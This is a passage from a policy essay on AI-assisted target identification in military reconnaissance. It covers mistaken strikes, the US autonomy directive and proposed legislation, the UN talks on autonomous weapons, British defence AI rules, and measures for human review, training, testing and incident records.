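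Secrecy limits what anyone can learn from this case. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but a fuller account emerged only about seven months later, from unnamed officials. Such officials may prefer to blame an old database, a contractor's software or the pace that political leaders demanded, depending on where they work. According to the War on the Rocks article, even an investigator with full access may be unable to reconstruct a decision if nobody can trace how software nominated the target. After a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, by contrast, reviewers could reconstruct what analysts had seen and assumed.

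### When people agree and are wrong

People also make such mistakes with no software involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes one from August 2009, when he led a platoon of Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

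He had several sources that agreed, as did the Patriot operators who shot down the F/A-18, but his sources may not have been independent. Snipers who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to take an unclear movement for the enemy, and the machine-gunners were probably looking where the snipers told them to. Exhaustion and fear would have made mistakes more likely. A machine would not have been tired, but it might have had the same bad information.

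Ramos accepts that AI could have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, but that close ground combat is full of rubble, deception and civilians. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, software can only compare such a scene with statistical patterns, while a soldier can weigh intentions and context, and more data will not give software that ability.

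The Patriot cases undermine Ramos's claim that the sky is predictable and easy for sensors. Hawley found that the airspace where Patriot operated was cluttered and ambiguous, and the crews there killed three friendly airmen. The strait would also be a hard case for Ramos because, although it is sea, it is full of boats that look alike from a distance. The amount of clutter and the share of friends and civilians are probably better guides to where a machine can judge than whether the fight is on land, at sea or in the air.

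Mistakes alone, whether one or many, cannot show whether people or machines identify targets better, because the error rate also depends on how many identifications each made. Suppose a force used software for 9,000 of 10,000 identifications, and 15 of the 20 wrong ones involved the software. The error rate would be about 0.17 per cent with the software and 0.5 per cent without it, even though most of the errors involved software. Even this comparison could mislead if commanders had given people the harder cases. No public source gives such totals for Patriot crews, Ukrainian drone teams or Maven's users.

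Which mistakes appear on this list depends on who gets hurt. Ramos learned of his error at once because the wounded were his own men and someone radioed him. The Tornado crew's air force held an inquiry, and the deaths of children in a school at Minab brought reporters and a UN mission. If the fire in Khowst had hit two shepherds on the next ridge, the platoon might have recorded two dead enemies. A fishing crew killed far from shore could be misrecorded in the same way, and the mistake would count as a success in the figures for the person or machine that made it.

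Ramos's best argument for keeping a person in charge is about accountability more than accuracy. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. This didn't help the two wounded Rangers, but it made clear who had to explain the mistake. The label on the Minab school passed through an old database, an analyst's unconnected note, several reviews, a hurried planning staff and software before somebody approved the strike. That person could also accept responsibility, but doing so would explain much less of what went wrong.

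## What current rules require

Most rules on military autonomy apply to weapons, so they barely apply to a drone used only for reconnaissance. The most detailed public example is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that replaced a 2012 version. It governs how the American armed forces design, test, buy and use weapons with autonomous functions.

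### Where a weapon becomes autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it, rather than an operator, selects the target. "Target selection" means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if it finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator, controls when it fires, and steers itself to the target.

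Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely the operator has chosen the target. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels is a specific group, but a type of vessel is not. If the pilot over the strait sends a missile to attack four boats that are sailing together, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the pilot sends it to attack any missile boat of a certain class within 20 kilometres, it is autonomous, because it selects the vessels itself. It is still autonomous if an operator watches and can stop it.

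Some missiles lock onto a target only after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous when crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator selected. This is easier on an empty ocean than in a strait where a fishing boat may drift into view.

Unarmed platforms fall outside the directive altogether, however autonomous they are, and so does anything that isn't a weapon system.

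| Arrangement over the strait | How the directive classes it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed aircraft enters weapon range and films, and the pilot labels the vessels | Outside the directive | No |
| Unarmed aircraft labels the vessels, and the pilot picks one for a separate homing missile | Aircraft outside, missile semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed aircraft labels the vessels, and the pilot selects each one it attacks | Semi-autonomous | No |
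| Armed aircraft attacks any missile boat it finds, and the pilot can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
| Armed aircraft does the same with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

The directive therefore leaves a commander almost free to send an unarmed machine into danger. That is reasonable with respect to exposure, since nobody dies when the machine is shot down. But the exclusion covers the machine's labelling as well as its flight. When the pilot picks a vessel from a list that the unarmed aircraft has labelled, the fishing crew's lives may depend on software that the directive does not regulate. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, bad advice about labels also changed people's decisions to fire.

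The directive still applies to the missile, whose operator must be able to exercise judgment over its use. It plainly excludes unarmed platforms, so it would be hard to win an argument that a scout wired directly to a launcher is part of a weapon system. A lawyer could still make that argument because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate dictionary.

### What human judgment has to mean

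The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how it uses force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack, and the word "loop" does not appear in its policy or definitions. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, then launching a weapon that picks the individual vessels.

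A loose standard has some merit because the right amount of judgment varies. A crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles has no time to approve each shot, while a crew watching a slow boat with nets on deck usually has minutes. A single rule strict enough for the boat would make the missile defence too slow to work. But DiNapoli's complaint that "loop" sets no minimum for the human's contribution also applies to "appropriate". Also, the requirement concerns the weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it even if a hurried crew never exercises the judgment the design allows.

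Other clauses are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. This is the closest the directive comes to a rule for a jammed radio link. It doesn't require a weapon to stop whenever it loses contact, so one that is still within its permitted area and time can apparently continue its attack without an operator.

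The directive requires the operator's screen to clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules don't require it to show the software's confidence level for a particular vessel, although such a figure helped Wang's students catch a scout robot's mistakes. The directive also requires data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. The person approving a strike might still not know that a database entry was ten years old, even if an auditor could find out.

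The directive sets no numerical standard for reliability. It requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, which it explains as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Simpson and Müller wanted a stricter test, with the risk to civilians as low as the technology allows. They also wanted governments to set the tolerance level. The directive instead makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

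### Who approves, and what they can skip

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Before development, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", such as the fishing boat. Before service, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

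Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and if they target objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the second exemption when the battery protects a base. A piloted aircraft presumably counts as an object, so the condition would not have protected the F/A-18 that a Patriot interceptor destroyed in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review, and lower-level officials approve them.

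A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, but its text doesn't mention sudden or massed attacks. If engineers gave the scout over the strait a gun to shoot down incoming missiles, the gun could probably enter service without the senior review. An official might also argue that the exemption covers firing on the launcher. A force that sends a scout into danger may want to protect it, and the scout can then gain authority to attack through this exemption.

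In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review.

Changes to an approved weapon require a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are "substantially" different. This can be hard to judge when identification software is retrained. An update might stop the software from confusing cranes with launchers but cause more errors with radar masts. The mission and targets would be the same, so officials would have to decide whether the algorithm had changed enough to require a review. Testers must at least check that an update has not degraded critical safety features. The directive does not specifically require them to check whether crews who knew the old version's weaknesses have learned the new ones.

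The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. Personnel also remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. That includes the engineer who set a threshold, the tester who measured the error rate and the commander who accepted it, but the directive doesn't divide responsibility for a mistake among them.

Its main term for a mistake, "unintended engagement", also fits misidentification badly. The term means force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, which describes a stray weapon better than one that hits its selected target after software has mislabelled it. If software labels a fishing boat hostile and a commander approves a strike, the missile hits the boat the commander meant to hit. A sensible investigator would probably still say that nobody intended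 to target fishermen.

### The order to revise the directive

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump issued in June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no public copy of a new directive had come to light by early December. The department may have finished one without publishing it, so the 2023 text is the latest known public version but may not be the latest in force.

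The memorandum gives few details about what the revision should contain. The revision must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and fit a policy of faster adoption with fewer barriers. The memorandum doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, but it requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person who watches the labels accumulate and removes the wrong ones would meet that definition, and a person who discovers the error after the strike might also meet it.

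The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It has no similar clause on who is accountable for a mistaken attack. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may cover what the public text omits.

Joint targeting doctrine bears more directly on reconnaissance. It sets out how American forces decide what to fire at, wherever the information comes from, so it can cover an identification made by an unarmed aircraft. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future contrasts humans initiating actions, as they do today, with AI initiating them while a human monitors. According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require completely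 autonomous systems.

The chapter describes a possible future and authorises nothing by itself. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But moving humans from initiating to monitoring resembles the change from consent to veto in the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, where participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected when the software confirmed its own labels. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

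### Proposals in Congress

The department can rewrite its own directive, but Congress could put parts of it into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomy to its draft of the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to keep records of its target selection data and logic.

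The draft would write the directive's review process into law and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, so the committee was setting conditions for their spread rather than trying to prevent it. The department's operational testing office would do much of the checking, though the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

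The committee took large parts of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The bill covers more of reconnaissance than the directive does, because its design requirements apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates, as well as to autonomous weapons. On a natural reading, that includes unarmed scouting systems and software that ranks targets. The department would have to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and what human operators did, so that reviewers could reconstruct an attack. Such records would show investigators what the person who approved the strike on the school at Minab had seen.

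The duties have wide exceptions, however. All of them apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duties to allow supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that built a weapon to fly beyond radio range could claim that its design made intervention inappropriate. The bill would also require the testing office to certify a weapon before it enters service, but only if the weapon can select and engage targets without human supervision. Most weapons that an operator could watch and stop would not need certification, though many need senior approval under the current directive.

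Under Kelly's bill, "ultimate human responsibility" means that a commander or operator must be able to understand the weapon's circumstances, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. This ability is a sound precondition for holding someone responsible, since it is unfair to blame a person who could neither understand nor stop what happened. The bill doesn't specify who is liable when a person had that ability and failed to use it.

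Its most useful provision for misidentification may be a central register of incidents. The department would have to record cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. The history of Patriot lacks records of these near misses, and without them no one can work out an error rate. The committee's draft also includes a register. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a related programme in the House bill that would track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, so some version of the idea has a fair chance of surviving.

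None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July, eight days after the Senate fell short of the votes needed to begin debating its own. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported on 2 December that negotiations were in their final stretch and that party leaders might attach the bill to a government funding measure. If the bill is not enacted before the new Congress meets in January, it lapses. Democrats would then control the next attempt, having won both chambers in November according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

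### A command for autonomous warfare

The bill also matters for the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters that would oversee much of this equipment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for it on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for the department to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. Creating a new combatant command requires authority from Congress. If Congress does not grant it, the memo's fallback is for the secretary to delegate powers he already has.

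The Senate committee's draft either requires the creation of such a command, according to the Arms Control Association, or permits it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The command would be responsible for joint training and doctrine, among other things, so it could decide which identification tasks operators may hand to a machine and what error rate is tolerable.

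The memo's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly, keeping them supplied and "winning the cost exchange". A command that measures success this way has good reason to send machines into danger in place of people. It has no comparable reason to slow down identification, unless someone sets it a goal for limiting the number of vessels it misidentifies as well as one for the number of drones it fields.

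### What the definition should include

The dispute over definitions is largely about where in the kill chain the rules should begin. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, would include targeting software. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. DiNapoli would drop terms such as "human in the loop", which the directive already avoids.

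The Minab strike is a strong argument for rules that cover targeting software. The missiles went where people had sent them, so the strike would not have broken a rule that covered only what a missile does after launch, even though it relied on an out-of-date database entry. If the law regulates only the last step, a force can automate every earlier step and still describe its weapons as semi-autonomous.

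A wider definition could cover almost any military software, since even a weather forecast or a map can affect what somebody attacks. If three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve every program that sorts images, they would either delay harmless tools or approve programs without reading the paperwork. The term "autonomous weapon" would also no longer distinguish machines that can kill without a further human decision from software such as a program that draws boxes around ships.

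Regulators could avoid this by leaving the definition unchanged and adding separate requirements for identification. Any system whose labels can enter a list of targets would need a measured error rate, a record of where each label came from, and a named person who must examine the evidence before a strike. An unarmed scout could then fly anywhere without special approval, but its "hostile" labels would be subject to these requirements. Kelly's bill does part of this through its rules on records, though those rules apply to AI capabilities of every kind.

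### What the law of armed conflict adds

International law already applies to the scout's output because it governs attacks regardless of what the Pentagon's definitions cover. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the rules as requiring parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

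The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts its basic duties as customary law. The protocol's rules on attacks concern civilians on land, so a fishing crew at sea would depend mainly on the customary law of naval warfare. That law has similar rules on precautions and gives small coastal fishing boats special protection as long as they only fish.

Under these rules a machine can gather evidence, but the people who plan or order the attack still have the duty to verify. A commander cannot meet that duty by saying that the software was supposed to check. How much checking the law requires depends on what is feasible. A commander may reasonably decide against a second look if it means flying a pilot back into missile range. Sending a machine back risks far less, so it is much harder to call the second look infeasible, though an urgent threat to a friendly ship could still make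 it so.

Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must also treat that person as one. If there is doubt about whether a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is serving the enemy, the attacker must presume that it is not. The rule gives no percentage for doubt, so an engineer cannot use it to decide whether to set the threshold for "hostile" at 91 per cent or another figure. It also gives no protection when a label removes the doubt, because nothing prompts a planner who sees only "Revolutionary Guard facility" on the screen to ask whether the building is a school.

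A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whatever software they used. Individuals are harder to hold accountable, because an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a war crime. If the software had performed well in tests and nothing on the screen contradicted its identification of the target, a court might convict nobody.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and helps victims of war, considers the existing rules insufficient for autonomous weapons. It has warned that users struggle to predict and limit the effects of these weapons, which makes the rules protecting civilians hard to obey. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a binding treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the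 rest. Because these proposals are about weapons, an unarmed autonomous scout would remain legal, and a commander who attacked based on its labels would have the same duties as before.

### British policy

Britain's standard is much like the American one. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. With suitable limits set, a weapon could choose individual targets by itself, so the British phrase is nearly as open-ended as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

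The ministry's wider rules on AI, issued in 2024 as JSP 936, cover more than weapons, so they would apply to a scout's identification software. They also require defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the safe and responsible use of AI. An investigator would at least know whom to question first, although such an officer oversees many systems and would not have made the decision about a particular boat.

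### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Many states and campaigners favour the standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to understand a weapon's use and be able to direct it. Its exact meaning is as disputed as that of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but control suggests some power over the weapon while it operates, whereas a commander can exercise judgment once, before launch. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and limits on others.

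Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. Russia's objections to procedure also led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

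The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to draw up an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiating an instrument.

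The compromise gives the experts a deadline and a clearer task, but any state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated treaties outside the convention, where no single country could block them. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way might discourage their use elsewhere, but it would not bind these three states, whose opposition had made it necessary.

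## Training, testing and design of the team

Commanders and buyers can change how a reconnaissance team works without a treaty, because they already decide what operators practise, what a machine may do alone and what the system records. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) set out 57 research objectives, scheduled over 15 years, and called them prerequisites for introducing AI safely into critical operations. Armed forces have introduced AI before much of that research was done. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) analysed 17 studies of how to divide tasks between people and machines, and several of the proposed methods had been tested only in simulation. The case for most of the measures below therefore rests on laboratory results, accidents and argument.

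### Which decisions stay with people

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, divide work between people and machines by first separating moral tasks from the rest. A decision is moral if it affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, and people should make all such decisions. A machine may do everything else. It may also carry out a moral decision that a person has already made, as a guided torpedo does.

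Designers who use the method start with the technology and the setting. They work with soldiers, ethicists and people who can speak for civilians to write scenarios in which things go wrong and look for points where values conflict. They then choose a pattern for sharing each task, try it in a laboratory and revise it. In one pattern, a drone searches an area by itself and a person takes over if civilians appear. In another, a person decides before take-off that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows this limit during the flight. A third combines limits set in advance with a human decision at the last moment.

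Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving the human an impossible task. Their example is a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to act, and becomes a moral crumple zone.

The method is hard to apply to borderline cases. A torpedo carries out a human decision, but it is less clear whether an uncrewed vessel does so when it has orders to attack whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave such cases to expert judgment. Their definition also excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would stop software from suggesting a label, yet in one of their own patterns a machine supports a person's moral decision with predictions and analysis. The pattern is more practical, but it allows the influence that the definition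 was meant to exclude.

Eight soldiers tried an early scenario in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill through a town after an explosion, with unarmed, dog-shaped robots as teammates. Some said human control mattered, but they did not want to approve many of the robot's actions. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, and some could not tell whether a robot in front of them was hostile. The trial exposed problems that the designers could fix. The designers had not yet assigned any patterns to the teams, so the trial does not show that the patterns prevent mistakes.

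### One mission over the strait

Suppose that 12 vessels need a close look before a friendly ship sails through. The pilot stays out of range, and an unarmed aircraft makes the close passes. The method might divide the mission like this:

| Task | Who does it | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find and track vessels | Aircraft | It continues |
| Decide where close passes are worthwhile | Commander sets the area, minimum height and number of passes, and the aircraft picks the order | It finishes the current pass and leaves |
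| Respond to unexpected civilians | Aircraft climbs and alerts the pilot, who decides whether it returns | It stays high |
| Label a vessel | Pilot, from the video and the software's suggestion | It brings the video home and reports "unidentified" |
| Report a vessel as hostile | Pilot, who names the evidence | Nobody reports it as hostile |

The designers would then check whether the pilot can do all this. If a close pass takes 4 minutes and studying its video takes 3, the pilot has a minute to spare per vessel and finishes after 51 minutes. With a second aircraft, two videos arrive every 4 minutes and take 6 minutes to study. The pilot has finished only six videos when the last pair arrives at minute 24, and needs until minute 40 to finish them all. To keep pace, the pilot would have to cut each review to 2 minutes and do nothing else.

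But the pilot is also flying an aircraft, so even the first arrangement may be impossible. The designers would probably move the labelling to an analyst on the friendly ship, which would require another person and another radio link.

### Separate permissions

In the table, the aircraft may enter dangerous areas but may not identify what it finds there without human review. Control software could enforce this with separate permissions for entering weapon range, reporting labels without review and engaging. Each permission would specify the area it covers, when it expires and who granted it. A commander could then send the aircraft into range more freely without accidentally accepting its labels as well.

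Support for this measure is mainly theoretical and comes from the worked example, where sending the machine and keeping a human judge had the lowest expected loss. The players in the Georgia Tech game had no setting for labels, so their behaviour can't show how crews would use one. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) comes close to requiring the measure. It obliges projects to analyse who does what in every mode and at every level of autonomy, to prevent gaps in accountability.

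Separate settings take time to manage, and a hurried crew may switch them all on. Bode (2025) raises a deeper objection in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, where she doubts that anyone can divide the work so neatly. She argues that people and machines working together share the ability to decide and act, and warns that the human in the loop can become "ornamental". Even if only the pilot may label vessels, the pilot still depends on the aircraft for the camera angle and on the software for the order in which contacts appear.

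She is right that a permission does not guarantee that the judgment is good. But she also suggests that giving machines a larger role may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. A commander can act on that difference only if the two functions have separate settings.

### Limits before take-off and discretion in flight

People who set limits before a mission have more time to think and consult a lawyer than people who decide during it, but they know less about what the aircraft will meet. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while leaving room for late changes. As an example of a limit already in use, they cite Goalkeeper, a naval gun that fires by itself only at fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

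JSP 936 requires measures that limit an AI system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function. British government scientists Boardman and McNeish point out in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for a NATO research meeting, that limits set in advance may be the only feasible control when an enemy jams the link or events move too fast. They stress that planners must then foresee the moral and legal contingencies, and mention abort criteria as one tool.

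Limits on the aircraft take time to plan and can lead to missed chances, such as a suspicious boat 200 metres outside the permitted area. They also go out of date, and the soldiers in the Dutch trial said that missions seldom follow the plan. One compromise would be to let the operator tighten limits alone but require a second person's agreement to loosen them. An operator who saw a ferry could then keep the aircraft away at once, but could not extend the search alone in the excitement of a chase. Tightening limits also carries a risk, because a missile boat that nobody inspects may later fire on the friendly ship.

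### How many aircraft one person can handle

The strait example gives a rough rule for a cap. One person can review at most

time between close passes ÷ time needed for each judgment

aircraft. With 4 minutes between passes and 3 minutes per judgment, the answer is one. If each aircraft makes a close pass only every 12 minutes, it is four, but with no time left for anything unexpected.

The general case for limiting how much one person supervises is strong. The National Academies conclude from 30 years of research that people are poor at monitoring complex automation, and Boardman and McNeish note that the number of systems may exceed what people can supervise. Neither source gives a figure, and the number of aircraft would be a crude measure because ten over empty water demand less judgment than one over a harbour. A cap on the number of labels awaiting review would follow the work more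 closely. When the queue was full, the aircraft could keep filming but could not add vessels to a list of targets. This would slow the mission or require more analysts.

Another option is to let software balance the work. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes a program that moves tasks between an analyst and a machine according to performance and physiological signs of workload. Its developers, who worked for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested the decision logic in simulation. Such a program could be useful for copying messages between screens. If it also took over labelling, no person would be judging the contacts when a dozen appeared at once, which is when a rushed mistake is most likely.

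### Time and evidence for the reviewer

Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of human control that NATO researchers developed. To have control, a person needs freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system and the ability to predict its behaviour. Someone who largely lacks these has what diplomats now call "nominal" control.

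A buyer could turn part of this list into requirements for the screen. The screen would have to open the video beside each label, show the source and date of any database entry, and reserve a minimum time for a "hostile" report. JSP 936 recommends that projects identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator, and that they add an expert check when AI supports important or risky decisions.

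A second check helps only if it is independent. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of wrong labels. Together they miss 16 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but 40 per cent if the second always copies the first. The National Academies warn that people are not "independent adjudicators" of AI recommendations, because the accuracy of the AI affects their own decisions. A reviewer could record a label before seeing the software's, but this may not be enough. Holbrook's participants answered first and still changed their answers in most disagreements with the AI, though they could not look at the picture again.

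Identification experiments and the Minab strike both support giving reviewers evidence they can use, but reviewing it takes time. Bode notes that air defence operators can have only seconds to authorise a shot. In such cases, the commander should rely on limits set in advance and should not count the operator as a safeguard when deciding whether to switch the system on.

### Training with the agent that will fly

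Crews need to train with the particular aircraft and software version they will use. They could read a page or two about where the software fails, then fly guided missions in a simulator while instructors plant wrong labels and cut the link. Deliberate disruption of this kind, which the National Academies call perturbation training, has sometimes worked better in all-human teams than teaching members each other's jobs. The Academies found no training material devoted explicitly to human-AI teams and called for practice with both accurate and inaccurate AI.

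Instructors have to plant errors because good software makes too few for trainees to practise catching. If 1 label in 20 is wrong, a trainee who sees 20 labels has a 36 per cent chance of encountering no mistakes. Making every third label wrong solves that problem but could teach crews to distrust the software, so instructors should also tell them its true error rate.

The Georgia Tech researchers gave the document and the practice to different groups, so they did not test whether the combination works better than either part alone. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people who received early guidance in using an AI partner teamed with it more robustly, and tended to score higher, than people who learned at their own pace. Their participants did a logistics task, so the finding is only indirect support for guided practice over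 the strait.

Simulators and instructors are expensive, and an update can make what they teach wrong. JSP 936 goes further than the American directive on updates. It requires testers to check old behaviour as well as new, and projects to involve users in the testing. If those users include a few trained crews, instructors will learn which habits to correct before everyone else flies.

### Testing people and machine together

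The National Academies expect a human-AI team to outperform its members working alone only if the people can predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. Testing the software alone measures none of these. The students who worked with the scout robot did worse than the robot would have done by itself, and testing only the robot would not have shown this.

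An acceptance test should have trained operators work with the software on the real screen to identify a realistic mix of vessels, and compare the team's results with those of the software alone and people alone. Testers would record who entered weapon range, who applied each label, and whether each mistake endangered a fishing crew or a friendly ship.

These details matter because a single total can hide a transfer of risk. JSP 936 says that a standard of "Globally At Least Equivalent" performance may suit AI that replaces an existing method. Suppose two pilots and one fisherman died over a campaign under the old method, and three fishermen died under the new one. The total is the same, but all the deaths are now among fishermen.

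Such tests would need about 1,500 vessels for each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 5 and 3 wrong labels per 100, or fewer if both arrangements judged the same vessels. At 3 minutes a video, the human review alone would take 75 hours. Recorded video would keep the cost down. If only 5 vessels in 100 were hostile, the test would include just 75 hostile vessels, too few to measure misses well. Testers would have to add more hostile vessels and adjust the results for their higher share.

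The software may change before the test is over, and operators may concentrate harder when someone is watching. Both are reasons to keep measuring after the system enters service, as JSP 936 requires, and to save a standard set of videos for quick retests.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how far British projects do any of this. The cover note to JSP 936 calls the document in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major part of the ministry had appointed its responsible officer by 2025. But AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, a guide for defence AI projects, lists the toolkit for assessing ethical risks as unavailable to the public.

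### Records for an inquiry

A useful log would let an investigator reconstruct each decision. For each vessel, it would store the permissions in force, the software version, the label and its confidence score, the images on the screen, how long the reviewer had them open, and every change to the limits. It would also keep correct identifications so that analysts could calculate an error rate.

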